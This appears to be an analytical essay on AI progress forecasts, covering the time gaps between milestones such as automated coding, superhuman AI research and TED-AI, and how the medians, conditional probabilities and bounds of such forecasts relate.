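Greenblatt is unusual in having published both kinds of figure. His median for AI research parity is early 2031, and his median for TED-AI is around 3.5 years later, in the second half of 2034. But his median for the *time* from parity to TED-AI, if parity comes before 2035, is "maybe around 1.75 years", half as long.

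He explained the discrepancy with a rule about sums: when two uncertain quantities are both right-skewed, their total has a higher median than their two separate medians added together. The TED-AI date is the parity date plus the gap, so if the rule holds, the median TED-AI date must be later than the median parity date plus the median gap. The difference between the two median dates is therefore longer than the median gap. Intuitively, each step might take a very long time, and a second step adds another chance of a long delay. The difference between the medians was also longer than the median gap in the exponential example when the gap was unrelated to the first wait.

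This is a good rule of thumb, but it doesn't always hold. Suppose two unrelated steps each have a 45% chance of taking one year, a 50% chance of taking five years and a 5% chance of taking fifty. Each step has a median of five years and a long tail of late dates. The chance that the two together take six years or less is 65%, because this happens whenever one step takes one year and the other takes five years or less. The later milestone's median is therefore six years away, only one year after the earlier milestone's, so the difference between the medians is much shorter than the median gap of five years. The fifty-year delays are too rare to affect the median, and each step is nearly as likely to take one year as five. This is unlikely to happen with smoother probability distributions, and Greenblatt's forecasts probably follow his rule.

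The condition on the 1.75 years is a bigger problem for Greenblatt's explanation. The 3.5-year figure covers all futures, but the 1.75-year figure covers only those in which parity comes before 2035. If slow futures tend to be slow throughout, as he believes, then the ones left out have some of the longest gaps. The two figures could then differ even if the rule about sums had no effect.

In the exponential example, suppose the condition keeps only the two-thirds of futures in which the first milestone comes earliest. If the gap always equals the first wait, the difference of medians is 2.8 years, and the median gap in the futures kept is 1.6 years. The condition causes all of that discrepancy, because the two figures would be equal without it. If the gap is unrelated to the first wait, the figures are 3.9 and 2.8 years. The condition doesn't change the median gap in this case, so the discrepancy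 comes entirely from the skew. In the half-and-half case, the figures are 3.4 and 2.0 years, and both the condition and the skew contribute.

The difference of medians in these examples is between 1.4 and 1.7 times the median gap under the condition. Greenblatt's difference is twice his median gap under the condition, which isn't surprising, since AI forecasts often have much longer tails than an exponential distribution. But these figures don't show that a difference of medians is double the typical wait, even in his forecast, because his view of how the dates are linked implies that his median gap over all futures should be somewhat longer than 1.75 years. He thinks it is also "significantly smaller" than 3.5 years, but its exact value is unknown.

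The two figures have different uses. Adding 3.5 years to early 2031 gives Greenblatt's median for TED-AI as of April 2026, while adding 1.75 years would give late 2032, nearly two years too early. But if parity arrives in 2029 and a reader wants to know how much longer TED-AI will take, the 3.5 years are irrelevant, and Greenblatt's typical wait would be 1.75 years or less.

He gives a 30% chance of parity and about a 26% chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028, which also allows a rough estimate of d at an early percentile. His probability for parity rises from 30% to 50% in a little over two years, or roughly nine percentage points a year. If his probability for full automation rises at a similar rate, it takes about five more months to get from 26% to 30%. So the two milestones are about five months apart at the 30th percentile. This figure is little help in estimating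 the gap at the median or the 90th percentile, where the slow futures count for more.

### Forecasting the gap directly

By December 2025, Lifland was giving probabilities for the gap between AC and superintelligence, as well as for dates. Superintelligence here means AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project reported that Lifland gave the gap a 30% chance of lasting less than a year and a 60% chance of lasting less than three. The project's model, run with Lifland's settings, had produced 26% and 43%. Lifland raised both numbers mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy, which could speed up progress considerably within a few years.

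These probabilities put Lifland's median gap between one and three years, and at about 2.3 years if the probability is spread evenly over that range. In January 2026, Lifland's median for TED-AI was the start of 2035, two and a half years after the AC median of mid-2032. Superintelligence is harder to reach than TED-AI, so its median can't be earlier, and the medians for AC and superintelligence must be at least two and a half years apart. This difference is again probably longer than the median gap, though possibly only slightly.

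Lifland's corrections to the model also show why the difference between two medians in one forecast shouldn't be applied to another, even when the same person produced both. Lifland's own median was about a year and a half later than the model's for AC and about a year and a half earlier for TED-AI, so the two medians were about five and a half years apart in the model but only two and a half in Lifland's forecast. Adding the model's difference to Lifland's AC median would put TED-AI in 2038, three years later than Lifland's own median.

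The one-year shortcut of April 2025 was reasonable if Lifland meant it as a direct guess at the difference between the medians. If he meant it as a guess at the typical wait, 2031 was probably too early to match his own beliefs. A year would still have suited Daniel Kokotajlo the following January, when his median for AC was late 2029 and the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) put his median for AGI at December 2030. It would have been much too short for Lifland, because the two disagree about the gap as well as the dates. In the spring of 2026, Lifland found that the AI Futures Project's model took one year to get from AC to superintelligence with Kokotajlo's settings, and 1.75 years when only the speed at which AIs improve at research taste was changed to Lifland's value.

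Their colleague Brendan Halstead avoided the shortcut altogether in the August 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues. The project's model simulates many possible futures, and each simulation has its own date for AC and its own date for TED-AI, so it also has its own gap. Halstead adjusted the gaps and the AC dates inside the simulations and only then read off a distribution for TED-AI:

- **A maximum gap.** For each simulation, Halstead drew a limit at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit at all, with equal chances. If TED-AI came later than the limit allowed, Halstead moved it forward. This stood in for the automation of hardware research, which the model ignores and which Halstead thought would make gaps of more than five years quite unlikely.
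- **A minimum gap.** With a probability of 25%, a simulation's gap had to be at least six months. Real AI research has many steps that must happen one after another, and the model may have missed some of them.
- **New weights.** The model gave AC a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead found this overconfident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%, by counting simulations with a late AC more heavily and those with an early AC less.

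The limits are crude. Half of the simulations limit the gap to two or five years, so the median gap can't exceed five years, regardless of the rest of the model. Still, this is the right order of steps, because each TED-AI date in the result comes from a simulated future with its own AC date and gap.

Under the new weights, simulations in which AC arrives after January 2035 count about twice as much as before, and those in which it arrives before 2030 count about six-sevenths as much. If the late simulations tend to have longer gaps between AC and TED-AI, reweighting for Halstead's doubts about the date of AC also lengthens the typical gap. Subtracting one median from another could not reproduce this effect.

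## Why is the time between milestones uncertain, and shorter if the first comes early?

Many of the same factors affect when AI reaches each milestone. If AIs learn research skills easily, they will probably automate coding early and the rest of research soon afterwards. If chips become scarce, both steps will take longer. Nobody knows how easily AIs will learn these skills or whether chips will become scarce, so forecasters are unsure about both the date of the first milestone and the gap before the next. If the first milestone comes early, it is more likely that conditions favour fast progress and that the gap will be short.

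### Three stages from today's AI to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model simulates AI progress in three stages. The first ends with the Automated Coder (AC), the second with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and the third with superintelligence.

The project estimated the length of the first stage from METR's "time horizons", which measure the length of coding tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a person. It extended the trend to the horizon it thought an AC would need, then adjusted for slower growth in compute and staff, for AI speeding up research, and for each doubling of the horizon being easier than the last. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers' coding, partly because it was unclear what time horizon an AC needs.

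In the second stage, AIs acquire the research taste of the best human researchers. This stage is shorter if automated coding speeds up research a lot, which depends on whether the company has enough compute to run the extra experiments. It is also shorter if AIs already have good taste when the AC arrives, or if their taste improves quickly. A SAR could therefore be years away if the AC has a beginner's taste, but might be only months away if the AC already chooses experiments as well as a typical researcher.

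In the third stage, AIs do all the research and each improvement helps them make the next. Whether this feedback gets faster depends on two quantities. Let m be the number of times research taste doubles when *effective compute* doubles. (Effective compute combines the amount of computing power used in training with the efficiency of the software.) Let β be the number of times research effort must double to keep up the same pace when software becomes twice as efficient, since good ideas get harder to find. If only taste improves, each doubling of the speed-up that AI gives to research takes

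b = 2^(β/m − 1)

times as long as the doubling before it. With Lifland's median settings in December, β was 0.315 and m was 0.248, so b was about 1.2 and each doubling took 20% longer than the last. But in 38% of the simulations the doublings became shorter, and in 17% b was below roughly 0.7.

These differences add up quickly. Suppose the first doubling takes three months and b never changes.

| b | Time for ten doublings |
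| --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 10 months |
| 1.0 | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 6.5 years |

The full model also includes new chips and better coding, which shorten the slow cases. Even so, the third stage takes only a few months in some simulations and much longer in others, where self-improvement stalls and progress has to wait for more compute.

The gap depends most on the "taste slope", a setting for how much AIs' research taste improves with a given amount of progress in effective compute. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland called it "by far the most important parameter for takeoff". In April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for it was 3.0 and Lifland's was 2.1. In Lifland's comparison, lowering it from 3.0 to 2.1 lengthened the step from AC to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years.

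The formula helps to explain why. Kokotajlo's slope is 43% higher than Lifland's. Raising m by 43%, from 0.248 to 0.354, would lower b from 1.2 to 0.93, so each doubling would take 7% less time than the last instead of 20% more. The evidence doesn't show which slope is right. The project estimated the slope from how quickly AIs had moved through the range of human ability on other measures. In August its three forecasters still used different medians of 2.3, 2.7 and 3.0.

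Lifland and Kokotajlo disagreed about when an automated coder (AC) would arrive, partly because Kokotajlo thought it would have to manage coding tasks that take a person one year, while Lifland thought the figure was 125 years. Using Lifland's figure in Kokotajlo's version of the model moved the AC date from October 2028 to December 2029.

### Why an early AC goes with a short gap

In the December model, fast self-improvement (a b below about 0.7) was about twice as likely when coding was automated early. It occurred in 35% of the simulations in which the superhuman coder arrived in 2027, compared with 17% of all simulations.

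The AI Futures Project gives two reasons why the gap tends to be shorter when the coding milestone comes early. First, some settings make automation more powerful both before and after that milestone, so they bring its date forward and shorten the gap. Second, the project linked the model's settings for coding and research taste, so that simulations in which AIs improve quickly at one tend to have them improve quickly at the other. That is a reasonable guess, since the same training methods may produce both skills, but it means that part of the link between early dates and short gaps is built into the model as an assumption.

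A change in the overall pace of progress has the same effect. *AI 2027* described AI going from full coding automation to superintelligence over the course of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the predicted speed. At that speed, the same step would start later and take about one and a half years instead of one, running from late 2027 to mid-2029.

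The pace of progress may also fall over time. AI companies have been increasing their compute and staff very quickly, but they can't do so forever. Leaving aside any help from AI, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and human labour to slow, and progress to slow with it. If AC arrives in 2028, the next step may still benefit from rapid growth, which may be long over by 2038.

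For example, suppose the second milestone needs 100 times as much effective compute as the first, and software stops improving. The gap is 3.3 years if companies quadruple their compute every year, and 6.6 years if they only double it. Better software would shorten both gaps, but slower compute growth matters most if AI self-improvement stalls, because progress then depends on getting more chips.

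Kokotajlo isn't sure that late gaps would be long. He suggested in December that if AC comes late, companies will have vast amounts of compute by then, and the first methods to reach the milestone will probably use it wastefully. AIs could then make rapid progress just by using it better. This is a serious objection to the argument about slower growth, because companies could have plenty of compute even if they were hardly adding to it. The gap would then depend on how much AIs could achieve with the chips companies already had, which nobody knows.

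### What does Anthropic's faster progress imply?

METR estimated in November that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Its team spent eleven weeks there, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate covers well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true speed was closer to 1.3 or 3 times the baseline.

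The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

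Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The case for an acceleration may therefore be stronger than the public numbers suggest, but readers have to rely on METR's judgment.

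Lifland and colleagues combined the doubled pace with the 80% share to estimate a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. They then kept only the simulations from their existing model that matched this speed-up in November 2026. In those simulations, the median date for SAR was February 2027, nearly two years earlier than Kokotajlo's median in August.

The date moved so far because, in this model, a large speed-up today is a sign that automation is powerful and that AIs already have good research taste, and both shorten the remaining steps. In the median simulation that passed the filter, AIs already had the research taste of a typical human researcher in September 2026, so they had little left to learn in the second stage. A forecaster who moved AC two years earlier in response to METR's report but left the gap to SAR unchanged would miss the effect on those later steps.

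But the February date depends on some strong assumptions, including that METR's central estimate is about right. If progress had sped up only by METR's low figure of 1.3, and AI was responsible for 80% of that, AI's contribution would be a speed-up of about 1.24. Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR's low figure is therefore consistent with his forecast, but its central estimate implies that he was badly wrong.

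The filter also assumes that the model is sound, even though Kokotajlo's version gave a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November less than a 4% chance. The simulations that remain are therefore unusual, and their settings may be compensating for something the model leaves out. Suppose someone had been 90% confident in the model and 10% confident in a rival that gave a speed-up this large a 30% chance. They should now put at least 45% on the rival, which might imply a much longer or shorter gap.

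Lifland and colleagues knew this and looked for reasons why their model had been wrong, without reaching firm conclusions. They also tried adding a second condition, that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May. This moved the SAR forecast later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is less steep than the rise in most of the simulations that pass the November test alone. Their simpler methods, most of which extended recent trends, gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. These methods also suggest that SAR will arrive soon, but February 2027 is at the early end.

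### Could a long gap follow automated coding?

A shortage of compute for experiments may slow research long after AIs have taken over the programming. Cotra used METR's estimate to work out how severe this problem already is. AI progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better software, and researchers mainly speed up the software. For overall progress to double in speed, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter about equally, that takes four to nine times as much research labour, the square of the software speedup. As researchers use up the easy ideas, they need still more labour to keep up that pace.

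Cotra concluded, with great uncertainty, that AI must now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. Staff had informally reported a factor of about twelve. That would be a large advance in automation, but it would also mean that results come only twice as fast when researchers work ten times as fast.

Under the same assumptions, if software accounted for between half and two-thirds of progress before the acceleration, quadrupling the original pace would take 30 to 49 times the original labour. That is about five times the labour needed to double the pace, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Human researchers couldn't supply this much labour, but AIs might. A long gap is likely only if the supply of useful AI labour grows slowly, or if labour can make up for a lack of experiments much less well than Cotra assumed.

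Retraining could also cause delays. When AIs find a better way to train models, they don't become more capable until the company uses it to train a new model. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model originally left out this delay, and adding it in August lowered its estimated probability of very fast progress.

Judgement may be even harder to automate. Researchers develop it partly by seeing which experiments work, so AIs may not learn it much faster than they can run experiments. Some of what AIs have learned will also stop being useful as research moves into new areas. METR's finding is only weak evidence against this concern, because it mostly covers tasks with clear answers. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

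Critics of *AI 2027* made a more general argument from Amdahl's law. Suppose research consists of 200 kinds of activity, and AIs do 190 of them almost instantly but can't help with the other ten. Research can then go at most 100 times as fast if those ten make up 1% of the work, and at most five times as fast if they make up 20%.

Defenders of the scenario replied that this can't describe a world with a SAR. By definition, a SAR can do the whole job of the best human researchers, including any part that would otherwise slow the work down. The SAR in *AI 2027* also had to work 30 times as fast as they do, so even the activities it did no better than a person would take a thirtieth of the time. The reply is correct, but it moves the disagreement to an earlier stage. If some parts of research are very hard to automate, AIs will take a long time to get from coding to SAR. The forecast behind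 *AI 2027* had assumed that this step would take human researchers between 1.5 and 10 years without help from AI, and a critic who began with Amdahl's law concluded that this was too short.

The reply is also weaker now that the AI Futures Project no longer requires a SAR to be 30 times as fast. AIs that meet the current definition might do research no faster than a team of the best people. They would probably be faster in practice, but even an AI that thinks very fast has to wait for a training run to finish. The supply of compute is therefore the main thing that could slow progress after SAR.

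AI might also transform research without ever completing the first stage. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) described a model with eight settings, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's. In the median case, it reached over 99% automation of AI research in late 2032, without relying on full coding automation or superhuman taste. By 2035, most simulations produced between 300 and 3,000 times as much research. If this is right, a few coding tasks that are hard to automate could delay AC for years while AI took over nearly everything else. Highly automated research would then come very soon after AC, or even before it. The forecast assumed that compute and software would keep growing at the rates of early 2026, so it doesn't include the acceleration that METR found later.

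### Mines, factories and robots

Milestones for physical production depend on things that software can't directly speed up. Cotra and Lee debated when AI could sustain itself and keep growing without any humans. Cotra thought this would more likely than not happen within 10 years. Lee's median was 50 years, with less than a 10% chance in the first 20 years and a 10–20% chance that it would never happen.

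They differ much less about AI's mental abilities. Cotra recalled Lee writing that he wouldn't be surprised if AIs had the necessary cognitive skills within ten years. Lee also agreed that AIs might be able to run a whole society by instructing people through earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace those people. His main doubts were about robots' bodies. Robots still can't match the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force. A prototype robot may also need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades.

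Cotra thought robots are held back more by their AI than by their hardware. Companies already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, perhaps tens of thousands, and better AI could make them useful. Lee replied that useful machines can still spread slowly. Six years earlier, he had written that sidewalk delivery robots would soon be everywhere because they worked well, but they still weren't everywhere. He expected it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots.

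Arithmetic supports Lee on this last point. If companies make 10,000 robots this year and double production every year, they will have made about 10 million after ten years, and will pass 100 million in the fourteenth year and a billion in the seventeenth. Cotra's ten years is therefore possible only if an AI economy can manage with millions of robots, as she thinks it could, or if production more than doubles each year. But even a billion robots would take far less than 50 years at this rate, so most of Lee's longer wait has to come from the time needed to develop a good enough robot, or from other obstacles.

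One such obstacle is knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee suggested that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra expected companies to train AIs on this kind of work well before then, because automating it would be profitable. She also expected the AIs to be good at learning by trial and error, and thought that very intelligent AIs might avoid needing humanoid robots by inventing tiny self-copying machines, partly based on biology. Lee thought this might take decades.

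If Cotra and Lee both had a median of two years from now for AC, Cotra's median for self-sufficient AI would come at most eight years later and Lee's 48 years later. A reader who knew only that they agreed about AC could infer almost nothing about when either expected self-sufficient AI.

An early AC might even lengthen the wait for self-sufficient AI. If robot factories will be ready in 2045 whatever happens in software, and AC comes in 2028 instead of 2030, the gap grows from 15 years to 17. Cotra would reject that assumption about robot factories, because she expects smarter AI to speed up robotics and perhaps to find a way around it. Lee's obstacles are mostly building, repairing and gaining experience, which faster software research would shorten much less. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic therefore gives Cotra a reason to expect self-sufficient AI sooner, but gives Lee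 a much weaker one.

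## What can a date for one milestone tell us about another?

In April 2026, Eli Lifland's median for the Automated Coder (AC) was mid-2030, according to the AI Futures Project. Under the project's December definition, a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) must also meet the standard for an AC. Lifland's probability for a SAR by any given date therefore can't be higher than the probability for an AC by that date, so Lifland's median for the SAR can't be earlier than mid-2030.

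Milestones related in this way are *nested*. Write F_A(t) for the probability that the easier milestone, A, has arrived by date t, and F_B(t) for the same thing with the harder one, B. If B requires A, then

F_B(t) ≤ F_A(t) for every date t,

and each percentile of A comes no later than the same percentile of B. Lifland's median for a SAR must have been mid-2030 or later. It could have been 2031 or 2100, or Lifland could have had no median at all, if a SAR seemed more likely than not never to arrive. The date for AC is a floor for the SAR date, but it gives no ceiling. It is also a floor only for the same percentile. A forecaster with an AC median of mid-2030 can still give a SAR a 10% chance of arriving by 2028.

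A date for the harder milestone sets an upper limit on the date for the easier one. In November, Lifland and colleagues all thought that a SAR would likely arrive in 2027. Readers could infer, without a new AC forecast, that each forecaster's median for AC was no later than the end of 2027.

This was also two and a half years earlier than Lifland's April median for AC. That doesn't contradict the rule, because Lifland had changed forecasts and the rule applies to two forecasts that one person holds at the same time. The forecasts must also rest on the same assumptions. If a SAR forecast leaves out deliberate slowdowns and an AC forecast includes them, the SAR date can easily be earlier.

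### Which milestones require which?

Small changes in how two milestones are defined can determine whether reaching one implies reaching the other. Under the simpler November description, a SAR only has to be worth more to a company than a team of the world's best researchers without AI. AIs with brilliant research taste and mediocre coding skills might pass this test by choosing such good experiments that they needed less code. The company would then have a SAR without an AC. Hardly anyone expects this, since coding is one of the things AIs do best, but only the December definition rules it out.

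An AI could qualify as a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) without being a SAR, even though AI research is a cognitive task. Under the AI Futures Project's exact test, a TED-AI may fail at 5% of remote jobs, and AI researchers hold far fewer than that, so an AI could pass while being poor at AI research. It could also need too much compute to count as a SAR, since the test allows it half of the country's AI compute for a tenth of the jobs, while a SAR may use only a few percent of one company's.

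To get from TED-AI to a SAR, we have to assume that AI research isn't one of the exceptions and that the AI is cheap enough. Greenblatt's stricter version of TED-AI makes the first assumption unnecessary. Both assumptions seem likely to hold in practice. Lifland and colleagues gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Anyone who accepts the assumptions and gives TED-AI a 65% chance must give a SAR at least the same chance of arriving by then.

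Automated coder (AC) and AI research parity are harder to put in order. A reader of the Redwood Research post noticed that Greenblatt gave AC a higher probability than research parity in every year, and asked whether AC should come after parity instead. It probably would if an AC had to replace a company's entire coding staff, since people may still do a lot of useful work at parity. But under the April test, which Lifland and colleagues kept in August, a company has an AC once it would rather lose its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

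If AIs write excellent code but can't tell a promising experiment from a hopeless one, a company might rather give up its engineers than its AIs, but giving up all its researchers would be disastrous. It would have an AC without research parity. The opposite is also possible. AIs with better ideas than people could do better research while still coding worse than the engineers, or while needing more than the 5% of compute that the December definition of AC allows. Neither milestone requires the other, so Greenblatt's order is a prediction that AIs will master coding before the rest of research. His tests of AI agents support that prediction.

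A forecaster may think milestone A is at least as likely as milestone B to arrive by any given year and still be unsure that A will come first. Suppose A arrives in either 2028 or 2030 and B in either 2029 or 2031, with equal chances for each year. A's probability of having arrived is never lower than B's, but if the two dates are unrelated, there is a 25% chance that B arrives in 2029 and A in 2030.

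AC is even less closely related to the AGI questions on Metaculus. A system could solve the interview-level programming problems in the harder question without being able to take over a company's coding work. An AC could also fail the question's other tests, or its developer could keep it secret.

In October 2025, the Metaculus estimates were August 2027 for "weakly general" AI and October 2033 for the harder question. Neither date is a lower or upper bound on the date for AC. Meeting the harder question's criteria doesn't strictly guarantee meeting the easier one's, because a system could pass every test on the harder list without having learned *Montezuma's Revenge*, which is only on the easier list.

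### When the order depends on the percentile

If neither milestone requires the other, one may be more likely to arrive by 2030 and the other more likely to arrive by 2040. Greenblatt's medians for TED-AI and for parity across the AI supply chain and in war are both in the second half of 2034, but he thought TED-AI was the more likely of the two at early dates and the less likely at later ones. In a comment on the Redwood Research post, a reader asked him why.

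Greenblatt replied that supply-chain parity needs lots of robots, or some radically new technology, but doesn't need AI as capable as TED-AI. If AI progresses quickly, TED-AI will probably arrive before anyone has built enough robots. If it progresses slowly, there will be time to build the robots, and AIs well within the human range may be good enough to run them. He added that his views on which milestone would come first might shift a lot, because people have done little serious analysis of how fast an automated industry would grow.

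The curves cross in a simple example where a hypothetical forecaster sees two possible futures. In the fast one, which has a 40% chance, TED-AI arrives in 2029 and supply-chain parity in 2031. In the slow one, which has a 60% chance, supply-chain parity arrives in 2036 and TED-AI in 2040.

| By the end of | TED-AI | Supply-chain parity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2029 | 40% | 0% |
| 2031 | 40% | 40% |
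| 2036 | 40% | 100% |
| 2040 | 100% | 100% |

One forecaster's median dates are 2036 for supply-chain parity and 2040 for TED-AI, but at the 30th percentile TED-AI comes two years before supply-chain parity. A reader who saw only the medians would conclude that the forecaster expected supply-chain parity first, and wouldn't know that the forecaster gave the opposite order a 40% chance.

The order of the medians can also change easily. If good news about AI progress raises the chance of the fast future to 55%, the medians become 2029 for TED-AI and 2031 for supply-chain parity. This reverses their order and moves TED-AI's median by 11 years, although the forecaster's beliefs about what happens in each future haven't changed.

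If B required A, B could never be more likely than A to have happened by a given date. A consistent forecaster whose curves cross must therefore think that either milestone could come first. But a forecaster can think this without the curves crossing, as in the earlier example with a 25% chance of B coming first.

### Dividing one probability by another

Greenblatt gives a 30% chance of research parity by the end of 2028 and perhaps a 26% chance of full automation of AI research by then. If full automation requires parity, we can divide 26% by 30% to get the chance of full automation by that date if AI has reached parity by then, which is about 87%.

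We first need to check that the milestones are nested, meaning that full automation implies parity. Under Greenblatt's 5% test for full automation, the AIs alone work at 95% of the company's full speed. Parity requires only that the AIs alone work faster than the people would with 2020 AI. Full automation without parity is therefore possible only if the people could reach 95% of full speed with 2020 AI, which would mean that modern AI speeds up research by no more than about 5%.

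Cotra's version of full automation allows a 25% slowdown, which corresponds to a speed-up of a third. Cotra described the AIs that would meet it as "somewhat better than parity" on Planned Obsolescence. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was already making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast by November. In practice, therefore, parity comes first under either definition.

Every future with full automation by the end of 2028 is then one of the futures with parity by the end of 2028. The conditional probability is

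P(full automation by then | parity by then) = 26% / 30% ≈ 87%.

In the remaining 4% of all futures, AI reaches parity by the end of 2028 but not full automation. These numbers are rough. If each of Greenblatt's figures could be off by one percentage point, the answer could be anywhere from 81% to 93%.

The 87% is an average over all the dates on which parity could arrive before the end of 2028. Full automation would have almost two years to follow if parity arrived in early 2027, but only weeks if parity arrived in December 2028. In the second case, its chance of arriving by the deadline would presumably be much lower than 87%. Calculating the figure for a later deadline would require a new pair of probabilities.

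In January, Cotra forecast a 10% chance of full automation by the end of 2026, a 5% chance of TED-AI and a 2.5% chance of self-sufficient AI. Cotra's demanding version of TED-AI should be able to automate AI research. If so, the forecasts imply a 50% chance of TED-AI by the end of 2026, given full automation by then.

We can't divide Cotra's 2.5% for self-sufficient AI by her 5% for TED-AI and conclude that self-sufficient AI had a 50% chance given TED-AI. That would be right only if all the futures with self-sufficient AI also had TED-AI, but AIs of fairly ordinary ability might be able to sustain themselves if they had enough robots. If none of those futures had TED-AI, the conditional probability would be zero. Cotra's two numbers are consistent with anything from zero to 50%.

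### What two whole distributions can tell us about the gap

Even if a forecaster publishes complete probability distributions for when two milestones will arrive, readers can't calculate the chance that the gap between them will be shorter than, say, three years. They would also need to know which dates for one milestone go with which dates for the other.

Medical researchers have the same problem. A trial can show how one group of patients does with a drug and how another does without it, but nobody can observe the same patient both ways. The trial therefore doesn't show how much the effect varies from person to person.

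The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov asked what limits two separate distributions place on the distribution of their sum. According to Zhang and Richardson (2024), in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables*, Makarov and Rüschendorf independently found the answer in 1982. Frank, Nelsen and Schweizer gave an elegant proof in 1987, using functions called copulas, which describe how two uncertain quantities go together. Fan and Park later used such limits to study the effects of treatments, in *Sharp Bounds on the Distribution of Treatment Effects and Their Statistical Inference* (2009). The gap G is a difference, B − A, and for a difference the limits are:

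- P(G ≤ s) is at least the largest value, over all dates t, of F_B(t + s) − F_A(t).
- P(G ≤ s) is at most 1 minus the largest value, over all dates t, of F_A(t) − F_B(t + s).

The earlier example with two exponential waits, each with a mean of four years, shows where these limits come from. The median gap there was 2.8 years, and B has a 15% chance of arriving within 2.8 years from now. If B arrives that soon, the gap must be shorter than 2.8 years, because A hasn't arrived yet. The chance of such a short gap is therefore at least 15%.

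The upper limit comes from A's 73% chance of arriving within 5.2 years and B's 59% chance of arriving within 8 years. In at least 14% of futures (73% minus 59%), A arrives within 5.2 years but B takes more than 8, so the gap is longer than 2.8 years. The chance of a gap of 2.8 years or less is therefore at most 86%. No other choice of dates gives a tighter upper or lower limit.

The range from 15% to 86% is very wide, even though we know both distributions exactly. In the original example the answer was 50%, because the gap did not depend on the first wait. If the two milestones always arrived at the same percentile of their own distributions, the answer would be 26%.

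| Length of gap | Lowest possible chance | Lowest if B can't come before A | Chance if gap and first wait are unrelated | Highest possible chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 1 year | 3% | 3% | 22% | 72% |
| Up to 2.8 years | 15% | 15% | 50% | 86% |
| Up to 5 years | 36% | 36% | 71% | 97% |
| Up to 8 years | 59% | 64% | 86% | Over 99% |

The extreme cases are strange but possible. If the mean gap is four years and 86% of gaps are shorter than 2.8 years, the rest must average about 12 years or more. Someone might believe this if they thought that automated coding would usually lead quickly to AGI, but that a very hard problem would occasionally delay it.

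### Does it help to know which milestone comes first?

The two limits don't use the fact that B can't come before A. Kim (2014), in *Identifying the Distribution of Treatment Effects under Support Restrictions*, showed that this kind of information can raise the lower limit but leaves the upper one unchanged. Kim applied the method to smoking in pregnancy, assuming that smoking never makes a baby heavier.

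The new lower limit comes from dividing time into stretches of at most s years. A can't come after B, so if A arrives after the start of a stretch and B arrives before its end, both fall inside it and the gap between them is at most s years. For a stretch from a to b, the chance of this is at least F_B(b) − F_A(a). Because the stretches don't overlap, we can add up these differences wherever they are positive and choose the division of time that gives the largest total.

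In the exponential example, a second stretch adds nothing until s is more than about five years. Knowing the order therefore leaves the range of 15% to 86% at 2.8 years unchanged, and raises the lower limit at eight years only from 59% to 64%. The median gap could still be anything from almost zero to about 6.3 years. *Bivariate distributions with ordered marginals* (2019) describes the way of pairing two ordered quantities that makes them equal as often as possible. With that pairing, both milestones would arrive at the same moment in 63% of futures.

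Knowing the order can help much more when the dates are far more uncertain than the gap. Suppose A is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 40 years, and B's distribution is the same but two years later. The two distributions alone guarantee only that the chance of a gap of four years or less is at least 5%. If B can't come first, we can add up ten four-year stretches that contribute 5% each, which raises the guaranteed minimum to 50%. In simulations, Kim also found that the order added more information when the outcomes varied more. Many forecasters are uncertain by decades about when AI will automate coding but expect AGI fairly soon afterwards, so their forecasts may be closer to this example than to the exponential one.

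Forecasts in whole years need extra care because their probabilities rise in jumps. Zhang and Richardson found mistakes in earlier work on such distributions, where the limits on the probability of "at most" and "less than" a given value can be very different. In one of their examples, two quantities are each either 0 or 1. The first has a 50% chance of being 1, and the second has a 40% chance. The chance that their sum is at most 1 is at least 60%, but the chance that it is less than 1 may be as low as 10%. Similarly, a table of year-end probabilities can give quite different answers for "within two years" and "in under two years".

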